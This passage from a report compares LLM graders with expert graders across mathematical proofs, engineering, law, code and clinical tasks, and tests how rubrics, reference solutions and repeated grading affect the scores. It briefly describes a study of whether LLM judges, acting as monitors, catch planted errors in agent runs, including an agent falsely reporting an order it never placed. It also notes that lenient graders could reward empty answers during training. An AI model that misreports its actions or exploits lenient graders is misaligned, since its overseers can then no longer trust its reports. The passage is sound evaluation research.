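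*Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (2026) scores engineering solutions in eight stages and lowers the scores for later stages when an earlier one goes wrong. In a blind comparison, student evaluators with a background in the subjects preferred this method to a plain average of the stage scores.

### Missing and invented assumptions

A missing assumption is harder to notice than a false line, because every line may be true for the cases the writer had in mind. In one QEDBench problem, solvers had to construct the dual of a plane graph, which is a network drawn without crossing edges. The dual has one vertex for each face (region) of the drawing, and it should have as many faces as the original has vertices. This works only if the graph is connected. For example, two points with no edge between them leave a single face, so the dual is one point, which has one face instead of two.

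None of the five models used the assumption, and experts gave all five proofs 0.5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave one of the proofs 0.9 and called the construction mathematically sound. That proof is well organised, and its error only becomes visible when someone tests it on a disconnected graph.

Another problem allowed infinite graphs. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Pro explicitly assumed the graph was finite. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 made the same assumption without stating it, by using an induction that requires a finite graph, even though an earlier part of its proof seemed to allow infinite ones. Experts gave all three proofs 0.25. Gonzalez and colleagues quote no grader's score for this problem, so it shows what experts check but not whether graders miss it.

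Models' proofs also rely on false properties. One algebra problem asked for a proof of a false statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof claimed that the polynomials in two variables, x and y, form a principal ideal domain, in which every ideal (a set closed under addition and under multiplication by anything in the system) consists of the multiples of a single element. The polynomials with no constant term form an ideal that is a counterexample, since none of them divides both x and y. Experts gave this proof 0, but nearly every grader gave 0.9 to proofs that relied on similar false properties. The counterexample is standard textbook material, so the graders' error was probably a failure to check the claim rather than a gap in knowledge.

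### Elements that are named but wrong

Technical answers often have to include particular items, and an answer can mention an item without getting it right. A grader faced this near-miss problem in the biology questions when deciding whether "no energy left to run" counted as an explanation.

*Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) found a related weakness in GPT-4o-mini's scoring of students' music analyses. The model scored reasoning more consistently than the use of technical terms. A word such as "cadence" is easy to find, but students may apply it to the wrong passage. The study suggests that teachers are better at telling whether a term is used correctly or just mentioned, though it did not test this directly.

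*Beyond Case Law* (2026) tested answers to questions about Korean statutes. Its LLM grader often accepted generic answers that left out a body they had to name, such as the Ministry of National Defense, but human evaluators failed them. The grader and the humans agreed on 88% of answers overall, and the grader's more common mistake was rejecting good answers.

A report can also lack a required item. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) asked three Claude models for a simple verdict on reports, some of which were missing a finding. Sonnet passed all of the incomplete reports, Haiku 83% and Opus 75%. The models had no instructions about completeness. An expert might have looked for the finding anyway, out of habit, but the models mostly judged what the reports contained.

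### Plans that would fail in practice

An engineering plan can be clear, consistent and impossible to carry out. Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *EngiAgent*, describe four ways in which this happens, using the example of scheduling a community's electricity and storage:

- The plan uses impressive terms but never states its variables or equations.
- It changes the data, which makes the problem solvable but makes it a different problem.
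- It breaks a physical limit, for instance by exceeding a capacity.
- It adds so many constraints that no real schedule could satisfy them.

In *EngiAgent*, Zhou and colleagues tested solutions to 53 engineering problems. One approach, which generates working programs, produced numerical results for 33 of the problems, but only 3 of those solutions were feasible. A grader that treated any numerical result as a success would have been wrong about the other 30. The paper does not measure how well graders detect infeasible solutions. *Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) examines feasibility judgments and concludes that models classify scientific claims as feasible or not based more on surface features than on the evidence given to them.

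The best-controlled test comes from medicine. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, used runs by AI agents, which are models that take actions in other software, here a test system of patient records. Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies with one planted error each. In some, the agent ordered ten times the right dose of potassium, skipped a laboratory test that had to come before the order, or reported an order that it had never placed. Six openly available models then judged the originals and the copies separately. The main measure was

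discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their correct originals flagged.

A judge that flags everything gets 0, however many errors it "catches".

Most of the planted errors left the agent's final answer unchanged, so judges given only the task and the final answer could not distinguish these flawed runs from correct ones (discrimination was −0.01). They still flagged 56% of the correct runs. Adding the agent's actions raised discrimination to about 0.5, and adding the data that the record system had returned raised it to about 0.8. With both, the judges flagged 7% of the correct runs.

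Much of what looks like poor judgment can therefore be a lack of information. But more text did not always help. Judges that also saw the agent's reasoning were worse by 0.18 at catching values that contradicted the record, perhaps because an explanation makes an incorrect value more convincing. Ghafouri planted the errors and assigned harm levels by rule, with no review by clinicians, so the results can't be used to tell whether doctors would have caught more.

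Graders can assess written plans well when the questions are precise. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), expert annotators answered yes-or-no rubric questions about 30 model-written research plans. GPT-5's answers closely matched theirs, with an F1 of 0.94, but all the graders tested had more false passes than false fails.

### Answers to a different question

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 was asked about minimum spanning trees, which connect all the points of a network with the lowest total weight, but it submitted an argument about the difficulty of a made-up problem called "12Partition". The experts' scale reserves 0 for proofs of this kind. GPT-5.2 Pro identified the proof as unrelated to the question but gave it 0.25 for being coherent. It also gave 0.25 to a proof about infinitely connected graphs submitted for a question about Venn diagrams.

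When a model timed out, the saved output was only a copy of the problem followed by an error message. Experts gave these outputs 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, in one case for "including the correct problem context and formatting".

This does not affect the false-pass rates in the table, because the pass mark was 0.9. It does raise average scores, and it would matter in training, where a model could receive some reward for an empty answer. The grader's comments show that it had detected the problem.

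A task can also be wrong. The spanning-tree problem asked for a proof of an equivalence that is false in one direction, and some models gave a counterexample. DeepSeek-V3 gave one of these answers 0.75 out of 1, and Gemini 3.0 Pro gave it 0.9. Both deducted points because the answer refuted the statement instead of proving it.

### A right score with a wrong diagnosis

DeepSeek-V3's comment on the spanning-tree answer also praised as accurate the claim that one of the two conditions is equivalent to having a unique minimum spanning tree. An expert marking GPT-5 Pro's answer to the same problem called that claim false and gave that answer 0.25. If the expert was right, DeepSeek-V3 was correct to fail the answer it graded, but it gave a bad reason and missed a real error.

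Something similar happened with the problem that asked solvers to build a Venn diagram from identical convex polygons arranged with rotational symmetry. Gonzalez and colleagues cite a theorem that rules this out for six or more polygons. Gemini 3.0 Pro rightly objected that the construction was impossible, but misquoted the theorem as ruling out three or more. That version is false, because three identical polygons placed like the circles in an ordinary Venn diagram would work.

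Zhao and colleagues examined diagnoses on a larger scale, using the 3,041 answers from a software course in Spain. The three graders, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, each scored coverage, reasoning and terminology separately, and gave a total and a short comment. The totals correlated fairly well with the instructor's marks (0.79 to 0.82).

The separate scores were so strongly correlated with one another (0.82 to 0.99) that an answer with a low score for terminology nearly always had low scores for coverage and reasoning too. A teacher could not have used them to identify a student's particular weaknesses.

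The comments differed from the instructors' as well. The table gives the share of comments that did each thing.

| Comment | Instructors | LLM graders |
|---|---|---|
| Points out a misconception, all answers | 15% | 5–7% |
| Points out a misconception, answers marked 0–2 | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Praises something, answers marked 0–2 | 23% | 47–57% |
| Suggests an improvement, answers marked 0–2 | 3% | 60–77% |

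On roughly a quarter of the weakest answers, the instructor named a misconception and the grader did not. The graders mostly listed what was missing. If a student confuses two kinds of software test, a grader may give a fair mark but comment that the answer "lacks detail", which leads the student to write more about the same wrong idea. The graders' tone also stayed positive on the worst answers, while the instructors' became slightly negative.

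Zhao and colleagues found misconceptions by searching the comments for word patterns such as "confus" and "incorrect", which would miss corrections worded differently. The instructors also wrote about 59 words per comment, while the graders wrote only 23 to 28, so length may explain part of the gap. The study doesn't show how accurate the score was on the answers whose misconceptions the grader missed.

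Studies that compare verdicts and reasons on the same outputs give more direct evidence. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), people and an automated inspector agreed almost perfectly on whether answers were right (kappa 0.93). They agreed barely more often than chance on whether each wrong answer involved one particular kind of failure (51% of cases, against 46% expected by chance; kappa 0.09). The people and the inspector used differently worded definitions, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

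A very small test in competitive programming was more encouraging. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro's assessments of written explanations of how to solve a problem with an expert's. Of the seven explanations that the expert considered wrong, the model gave the same reason for five and the same severity for three.

A grader can therefore give the right score while misdiagnosing the work, though nobody has measured how often this happens with expert-scored technical work. A grader can also give the wrong score while correctly identifying what the student did right. Habibullah and colleagues checked two sets of exam scores from graders instructed to be harsh. Among the submissions that got 0, 20% in one set and 43% in the other had comments listing points the student had earned. Anyone using the comments to decide what to fix in a model, or what to teach a student, has to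 test them separately from the scores.

### What specialists look for

In an early study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) compared experts' reasons for their judgments with GPT-4's. They recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. Each group read 25 pairs of answers to questions from its field and chose the better answer in each pair. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and both it and the experts explained their choices.

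GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time, while the dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time. For the psychologists, the figures were 60% and 72%. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, which is one pair out of 25.

The specialists' explanations showed that they looked first for wrong or harmful advice. One psychologist objected strongly to an answer that gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often didn't mention such problems and instead praised answers for being detailed and following the instruction. Both valued clarity, but GPT-4 usually treated thorough answers as clear, while the specialists wanted something short that a worried patient could take in.

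GPT-4 is an old model, but later work has found similar differences in other fields. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts preferred research questions from real papers to ones written by GPT-5.5, many of which they considered small changes to existing work, but LLM graders preferred GPT-5.5's questions. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) compared how models and software developers weigh 11 aspects of code quality and found significant differences on six. For example, when the task was to edit existing code, developers wanted precise changes, and models gave too little weight to clarity.

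The newest graders may have closed part of this gap in software. *sudo L7* (November 2026) compared graders with engineers on five programming tasks. On individual criteria, the models agreed with the main engineer 85–86% of the time, and a second engineer agreed 85% of the time. The models differed more when choosing the better of two attempts. Gemini 4 Argon and the second engineer each matched the main engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, while Claude Fable 5.1 matched on 13 and GPT-6 Astra on 9. The agreement rates on criteria are all slightly inflated, because when the graders were unanimous, both engineers saw that verdict before giving their own. Still, GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a grader can judge individual criteria like an expert but combine them differently into an overall judgment.

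### Does good style buy points?

If graders reward how an argument looks, proofs full of symbols should get higher scores. Gonzalez and colleagues measured how densely each proof used LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas. Density correlated weakly with the scores from Qwen 2.5 Max (0.17) and Llama 4 Maverick (0.16), two of the most generous graders. For GPT-5.2 Pro, the correlation was −0.04, which could easily be due to chance.

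A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in scores. It could also arise if better proofs contained more formulas, but that seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 Pro's scores followed the experts' more closely and showed no such correlation. Even so, formatting can't explain most of Llama 4 Maverick's 74.8% false-pass rate or any of GPT-5.2 Pro's 38.0% rate.

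Gonzalez and colleagues tested two more explanations. The first was that graders give higher scores to proofs by models from their own company. After allowing for the expert's score and each grader's general strictness, the largest effect was +0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale, for Gemini, and the effects for Claude, GPT and DeepSeek were slightly negative. The second was that the graders had trouble with the six-step scale, but the lenient graders were still lenient when the team asked for a plain pass or fail instead.

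*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) likewise found no preference for long answers or for a model's own family when graders had a rubric. A grader without these preferences may still miss errors in a related model's work if both models have the same weakness. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* points out that a GPT-based grader may pass a clinical error because GPT models in general fail to recognise it.

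An LLM grader can judge style much as experts do and still miss errors of substance. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), GPT-4o, which had the criteria and the correct legal analysis, marked models' answers to the written exam for a Polish appeals board. Its marks for language and style were close to the examining committee's, but it overlooked most of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee listed, and all its totals were too high.

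### When the grader is stricter, or right

A grader can disagree with an expert without having missed an error. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), OpenAI's o3-mini and teaching assistants graded 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. When rating solution quality, graduate and undergraduate assistants chose the same rubric level 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. On the last part, which built on the earlier ones, it agreed with either group only 33% of the time.

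The model usually graded more strictly than the assistants. It often found a real mistake but treated it as major when the assistants considered it minor. It also took off points for omitting steps that the course allowed students to skip, and sometimes for using a different approach from the instructor's. The assistants knew what the course had taught, but the model's rubric didn't include that information.

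Ma and colleagues describe other valid work that lost points. One model began an olympiad problem with wrong equations, started again and reached a complete proof. Human graders marked the final proof, but the LLM grader also counted the abandoned attempt and gave a score near zero. In a geometry proof, the grader treated every later statement about angles and lines as unproven because one point was mislabelled. The grader was generally right to penalise early errors, but a reader could have corrected this label and carried on.

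In law, the grader in *Beyond Case Law* marked down answers that were more specific than its reference. LLM code reviewers also reject acceptable work, which *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) calls "overcorrection". *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that LLM graders caught most cases of missing detail in generated text, but only by reporting it in many places where experts saw no problem.

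*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) reports an unusually thorough check of an LLM grader for both false rejections and false acceptances. The grader decided whether reported security flaws matched known ones, and two doctoral students judged a sample of 50 without seeing its decisions. The grader agreed with them on 48 and wrongly rejected the other two. The researchers then reviewed every match the grader had accepted in the study and found one false acceptance. The task was narrow, since the grader could compare each report with evidence of the known flaw, but the results show that LLM graders need not be lenient.

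Experts miss errors too. When the teaching assistants in Mahinpei and colleagues' study disagreed, it was often because one had overlooked a mistake. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), models looked for errors in cancer research papers. A human evaluator had found four errors in how results were presented, and GPT-5 caught only one of them, a miscalculated percentage. But GPT-5 also found three errors that the human had missed, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found two. Some models reported errors that did not exist, so a person still had to check each reported error.

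At least one of the reference scores in QEDBench is doubtful. An expert gave Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer to the Venn diagram problem 0.75, despite writing that it was wrong because it attempted a construction that seems to be impossible. Another answer got 0.5 because it named the right research paper and the problem was so hard, although the expert did not consider it a proof. A grader that gave both answers 0 would count as too harsh.

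## How rubrics, reference solutions and repeated grading change the scores

A team can give an LLM grader a marking scheme, a reference solution, both or neither, and can run it once or several times. Most of the studies described so far fixed these choices in advance, so they can't separate the model's effect on the scores from that of its materials. In October 2025, Ma and colleagues varied the choices one at a time on a single set of proofs.

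### The same proofs with more and less help

ProofBench has 145 problems from six mathematics competitions held between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Experts scored the 435 proofs on a scale of 0 to 7, and the average was about 2.4. Six models then graded the proofs under four conditions. Each table cell gives the share of scores within one point of the experts' scores, then the mean signed error in points.

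| Grader | Problem and proof only | With reference solution | With marking scheme | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 49.5%, +0.92 | 65.3%, +0.48 | 72.8%, −0.38 | 76.5%, −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | 46.5%, +1.03 | 57.0%, +0.80 | 74.9%, −0.18 | 73.2%, +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.6%, +1.50 | 39.9%, +1.29 | 70.0%, +0.15 | 62.7%, +0.63 |
| o4-mini | 49.5%, +1.57 | 61.3%, +0.95 | 69.5%, +0.31 | 67.6%, +0.76 |
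| DeepSeek-R1 | 33.5%, +2.58 | 30.3%, +2.45 | 68.5%, +0.42 | 66.4%, +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 31.9%, +2.61 | 36.0%, +1.89 | 50.4%, +1.00 | 39.7%, +1.82 |

When given only the problem and the proof, all six graders were too generous, by 0.9 to 2.6 points. Adding the marking scheme cut the size of that bias by more than half for every model, though GPT-4o, the oldest, was still a full point too generous. With both the marking scheme and a reference solution, o3 had almost no bias and came within a point of the experts on about three-quarters of the proofs. Two experts independently scored 41% of the proofs and were within a point of each other on 87.5% of those. The best grader, o3, matched the experts this closely about 11 percentage points less often.

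The reference solution was much less useful than the scheme. It clearly helped o3, GPT-5 and o4-mini, but the changes for Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 were within the margin of error of about ±5 percentage points. A reference shows a complete proof but not how many points a partial proof should get.

Adding the reference solution to the scheme raised every model's scores, by 0.3 to 0.8 points on average. This made o3 more accurate, since it had been too strict with the scheme alone, but it made four graders less accurate because they were already too generous. It isn't clear why the reference solution had this effect.

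A grader also has to be capable enough to use a scheme. Ma and colleagues tried two more open models. With the scheme, the share of Qwen3-235B's scores within one point rose from 41% to 67%, and its bias nearly disappeared. Llama 3.1 70B's share rose only from 26% to 28%, and it was still more than three points too generous.

Part of the benefit came from giving the grader the same scheme as the experts. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes with the same prompt, o3's agreement within one point fell from 76.5% to 70.0%, and with schemes written by o3 it was 70.4%. Both figures are about 20 points above the 49.5% o3 reached without any material, so roughly three-quarters of the improvement doesn't depend on sharing the experts' exact scheme. The experts could also consult AI-generated judgments, which may have raised all the agreement rates a little.

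o3 matched expert grades even more closely on proofs that were easier to grade. Ma and colleagues collected proofs from two small models on 36 of the problems, and experts gave about 70% of these proofs a 0. With both a rubric and a reference solution, o3 was within one point of the expert grade on 96% of the proofs. Without either document, it was within one point on 60%, which is worse than giving every proof a 0.

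### Why the scheme matters most for weak proofs

Ma and colleagues compared o3's scores with and without the two documents. Without them, o3 gave the higher score in over 60% of cases, mostly on weak proofs. When it had the documents, o3 gave strong proofs, which experts had scored 5 to 7, 0.8 points more on average. The documents therefore spread the scores out, whereas a general instruction to be harsher would have lowered them all.

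Their explanation is that a grader without a scheme can't tell how much of the problem a partial answer has solved. In the olympiad problem about the roots of a polynomial, the opening reduction to a simpler case earns only 1 point out of 7, because the three steps after it are worth 2 each. Without those steps to compare against, a grader may treat a tidy reduction as half a solution. On one Putnam problem from 2022, the informed grader found that an inequality central to the proof fails for some values and gave 1 point, while the uninformed one called the proof "essentially correct" and gave it 7.

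If this is right, the trouble should be worst on problems the grader can't solve. On problems where o3's own proof scored 2 or less, the uninformed grader gave scores averaging 1.4 points higher than the informed one's. But those problems also had the weakest proofs, so this could be the same effect measured twice.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with answers, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a widely used chatbot test. Six models, the newest from 2024, answered all 200 questions. Experts marked each response correct or incorrect, and five of the same models then acted as graders. The team therefore knew which questions each grader could answer.

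In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each lease year. The task is to work out how the lease affects the 2023 accounts. The cost has to be spread evenly over the lease, so the $21,000 total comes to $10,500 a year, or $7,875 for the nine months in 2023. A grader that doesn't apply this rule might accept $3,000, the amount the company paid in 2023.

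In one task, graders had to pick the correct answer from a pair. When GPT-4o used its own answer as the reference, its kappa with the experts fell from 0.86 on questions it could answer to 0.16 on questions it could not. An expert's reference restored much of the agreement on the questions it could not answer, so their difficulty alone can't explain the drop. With expert references, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better than GPT-4o without them.

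An incorrect reference can lower a grader's agreement with experts more than having no reference. Krumdick and colleagues edited the experts' references to end in a wrong answer and tested their effect on questions that GPT-4o could answer. Kappa was 0.69 with the correct references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the wrong ones. Flawed references also occur in practice. Of the 40 that GPT-4 had written for the MT-Bench questions, 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

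Lacking a reference solution should hurt newer models' grading less, at least on problems they can solve. *Beyond Benchmarks*, the MathArena paper, reports that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, so it should need a reference for such problems less than o3 did. This is a prediction from the mechanism rather than a measured result.

### Facts the grader can't work out

A grader's ability doesn't help when the answer depends on data it doesn't have. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (November 2026) used 755 questions about research on perovskites, a class of materials for solar cells. Many required statistics from across the literature, such as a median or a record value. The correct answers were computed from data, without expert judgment.

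Without the reference answers, Claude Opus rejected 31% of the correct answers. Adding eight retrieved passages from the literature didn't help (it rejected 33%), because eight passages can't confirm a median over a whole field. Here the missing reference made the grader too strict, whereas on olympiad proofs it had made graders too generous. Graders may accept a proof because they find its argument persuasive, but they have no grounds for accepting a bare number they can't check.

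Incomplete references also make graders too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), grading 624 answers to open-ended factual questions against references produced 66 errors that were too strict and 5 that were too lenient. Most of the strict errors occurred where the references left out an acceptable answer. On 26 answers that were marked wrong when graded against the references but that people judged correct, graders with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while graders with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78. Retrieval helped here, probably because a single passage can be enough to check a single fact.

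A proof grader with one reference solution faces a similar risk when a student uses another method. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) found that increasing the number of references from one to five raised 11 graders' average accuracy only from 81.4% to 82.3%. It tested general tasks, such as following instructions and writing summaries, so extra references may help more in mathematics, where methods differ more.

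Giving an LLM grader the raters' own rubric doesn't always make its scores match theirs. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human raters on a chatbot's answers about student policies. GPT-5.4 was given the same 0–2 rubric as the raters, plus three example gradings. Its average score for whether an answer was supported by the retrieved text was only 0.04 higher than theirs, but its average for correctness was 0.20 higher, with a linear-weighted kappa of only 0.14. The grader was given the retrieved text, which may be why its average was closer to the raters' on support than on correctness.

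### Stricter instructions and extra steps

Ma and colleagues also varied how strictly the grader had to follow the marking scheme. Under the flexible instructions it could match a valid alternative method to equivalent checkpoints, while under the strict ones it was told to penalise any deviation. The grader received the marking scheme and the reference solution in both cases. The last column gives Kendall's tau, which measures how closely the grader's ranking of proofs of the same problem matches the experts' ranking, with 1 for a perfect match.

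| Grader | Instructions | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Flexible | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| o3 | Strict | −0.30 | 1.10 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Flexible | +0.63 | 1.34 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strict | +0.32 | 1.23 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Flexible | +0.76 | 1.37 | 0.48 |
| o4-mini | Strict | +0.40 | 1.27 | 0.44 |

Strict instructions lowered all three graders' scores by 0.3 to 0.4 points, which helps if a grader is too generous but makes an unbiased one too harsh. They also made all three slightly worse at ranking the proofs. This is a simpler reading of the results than Ma and colleagues' conclusion that strong models can be trusted with flexible instructions and weaker ones need firmer guidance.

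Splitting the grading into steps had much the same effect. In one version, the model first decided whether the proof was correct and listed its errors, then used that list to assign a score. This lowered o4-mini's bias from +0.76 to +0.32 and its average error from 1.37 to 1.25, but raised o3's average error from 0.96 to 1.07. In another version, the model graded the proof, criticised its own grading and then gave a final verdict. For o3, the criticism reduced the average error slightly, from 1.11 to 1.06, and the final verdict lowered scores again without reducing the error further.

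A marking scheme can also introduce new grading errors. Ma and colleagues' best set-up scored 10.8% of proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low. One cause of the low scores was penalising a single flaw twice. The scheme for the polynomial problem gives 2 points for the central lemma and also caps the total at 5 if the lemma is flawed. A proof that is perfect apart from its lemma should get 5 under either rule, but it gets 3 if the grader treats the cap as a further deduction. In real cases, a single error could reduce the score for a proof with substantial progress to 0.

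The grader sometimes made the opposite error when a proof followed the structure of the scheme, with the expected lemmas and conclusion, but its central claim was false. It awarded the points for each part without checking the claim that connected them.

### One full rubric or one item at a time

The RAND study by Dev and colleagues gave the grader largely the same criteria in different ways. The simplest method put the whole rubric into one prompt. Item-by-item grading used a separate call for each required item and added up the results. In a third method, a model rewrote the rubric with more detailed rules and examples. A fourth used DSPy, a program that tries many versions of a prompt and keeps the one with the smallest error on practice answers.

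The table shows mean absolute errors for the 48 biology answers, as fractions of the full scale. An error of 0.12 on a ten-point question would be 1.2 points.

| Grader | Full rubric | Item by item | Rewritten rubric | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.129 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 | 0.149 | 0.283 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.192 | 0.213 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 | 0.184 | 0.204 |
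| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 | 0.258 | 0.251 |

The two larger models did best with the full rubric, and the three smaller ones did best item by item. With 48 answers, most of these figures are uncertain by about ±0.05, and only Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement is large compared with that. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble applying many criteria at once. Item-by-item grading was also more accurate on questions with longer lists of criteria, perhaps because errors on separate items partly cancel out.

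On a second set of tasks, in which AI agents tried to order DNA from a supplier through its software, item-by-item grading was instead worse for all five models than grading with the full rubric. GPT-4.1's error rose from 0.038 to 0.086.

A fifth method suits rubrics without a fixed list of items. A model broke the rubric into a tree of criteria and sub-criteria, and a program adjusted their weights. Dev and colleagues tried it on school essays and on HarmBench, a safety test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. It was less accurate than grading with the full rubric for every model on both tasks.

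Automatically rewriting the rubric sometimes made grading much less accurate. On HarmBench, the rewritten rubric raised the error from 0.10–0.15 to 0.44–0.52. On the DNA tasks, four of the five models had the same error with DSPy (0.188), which suggests that the new prompt led all four to give the same scores.

The practice answers may explain some of this. To save expert time, the team had one model write answers meant to deserve a particular score, and kept an answer only if a second model gave it that score. This filter removed the answers on which the two models disagreed, which are probably the borderline cases a grader most needs to practise on.

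In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), the grader, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers to requests from company staff. For written content, its kappa with the experts rose from 0.49 to 0.79 when it had to pass or fail each answer on every criterion before giving an overall verdict. This seems to contradict RAND's preference for simple prompts, but the 0.49 came from a prompt with no criteria. Some of the gain must therefore come from having criteria, as it did in ProofBench, rather than from checking them one by one.

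Asking graders for more reasoning doesn't reliably help either. In *L2-Bench* (2026), which tests models on language teaching, graders given a reference answer did worse when told to reason step by step than when asked directly for a verdict.

RAND tested no reasoning models as graders, because they cost more, took longer and gave less repeatable results. Its five models were also old when the report came out in April 2026. Separating the criteria may be unnecessary for a model that works through them before replying, so it could help small models less today.

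In QEDBench, a stricter rubric barely changed the correlation between GPT-5.2 Pro's scores and the experts' (0.69 and 0.67), which is less surprising given the results above. The ProofBench graders improved because the scheme gave them new information about what each part of the solution was worth. RAND's methods mostly rearranged criteria that the grader already had, and a stricter rubric mainly changes how harshly the grader applies them. Correlation also stays the same if every score moves by the same amount.

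### Running the same grader again

A model can score the same proof differently on different runs. Ma and colleagues ran o3 five times with the marking scheme and the reference solution, then combined the scores.

| Score used | Mean absolute error | Within one point | Mean signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, on average | 0.981 | 75.5% | +0.02 |
| Mean of five | 0.940 | 69.7% | +0.02 |
| Median of five | 0.926 | 77.7% | +0.01 |

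The median of the repeated runs did slightly better than a single run on every measure. The mean had a smaller average error than a single run but was within one point of the expert's score less often, because it can be a fraction. A score of 3 is within one point of an expert's 2, 3 or 4, while 3.4 is within one point of only 3 or 4.

The gain is small because most of the error is the same on every run. The squared error of an average splits into two parts:

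squared error of the average of *n* runs = error shared by all runs + random variation between runs / *n*

In the o3 test, the typical squared error was about 1.60 for one run and 1.37 for the mean of five runs. This implies that random variation between runs contributes about 0.29 to the single-run error, or less than a fifth of it. Averaging more runs wouldn't bring the squared error below about 1.3. Averaging can't remove a bias, because if five scores are each a point too high, their average is too.

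An LLM grader's scores can vary little between runs, which limits what averaging can change. In *SECQUE* (2025), a test of financial analysis, a grader scored each of 124 answers five times as 0, 1 or 2. The most common totals were 0, 5 and 10, the totals that result when all five runs agree. Combining the runs improved the match with human scores by up to 4%, but the combined grader was still weak at telling partly correct answers from incorrect ones.

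Ma and colleagues' grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median score. They used it to pick the best of o3's 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Its choices had an average expert score of 4.14 out of 7. The choices of an o3 grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, and always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have averaged 4.62.

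ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the simple grader and the experts. It beat the simple grader partly because labelling proofs only as correct or incorrect leaves many ties. On hard problems, the simple grader may label all 16 proofs incorrect even though some are much closer to correct than others. ProofGrader also beat a tournament in which o3 compared every pair of proofs, and it used 80 gradings per problem while the tournament used 120 comparisons. A constant bias in the scores doesn't affect the result here, because only the order of the proofs matters.

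### Combining different models

If repeated runs of one model share their errors, different models might still make different errors, and current practice often relies on this. *GPBam* (2026), a set of German law exams published in November, takes the median score of three open models from different developers. The graders also score three control answers per case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and an answer that just repeats the facts. A team can detect a problem with a grader's scale without an expert if the grader gives the first a middling score or the other two a decent one.

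Different models also share many errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared the median of three LLM graders with the best single grader on several test sets. The median never beat the best single grader, trailed it by up to 12.8 percentage points, and did significantly worse on three sets, including one of chemistry answers. On 92 HealthBench judgments that another automated grader had got wrong, the three LLMs repeated the wrong verdict 56% of the time, compared with about 28% expected if their errors were independent.

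The comparison favours the single grader because the researchers picked it as the best using the same answers they tested it on. A team without expert scores doesn't know which model is best, so taking the median score across models can still be a reasonable way to avoid relying on the worst one.

MathArena's team used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. According to *Beyond Benchmarks*, Gemini first rewrote every proof in a standard format without changing its mathematics, so that presentation would matter less. The graders could run code to check calculations. If their scores were within two points, the lowest one counted. The team had intended a limit of one point, which it recommends for future evaluations, but a bug made the limit two. If the scores were further apart, each grader read all three assessments and scored the proof again,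 and the lowest new score counted.

The team chose the lowest score because, in its experience, LLM graders are too generous. Taking the lowest works well if they are. Suppose three graders are each independently right half the time and a point too high the other half. The lowest score is then too high only when all three are, one time in eight, so the average error falls from +0.5 points to about +0.1. But if each grader is right 60% of the time and otherwise equally likely to be a point too high or too low, the lowest score is nearly half a point too low on average. Both effects are smaller if the graders tend to make the same errors.

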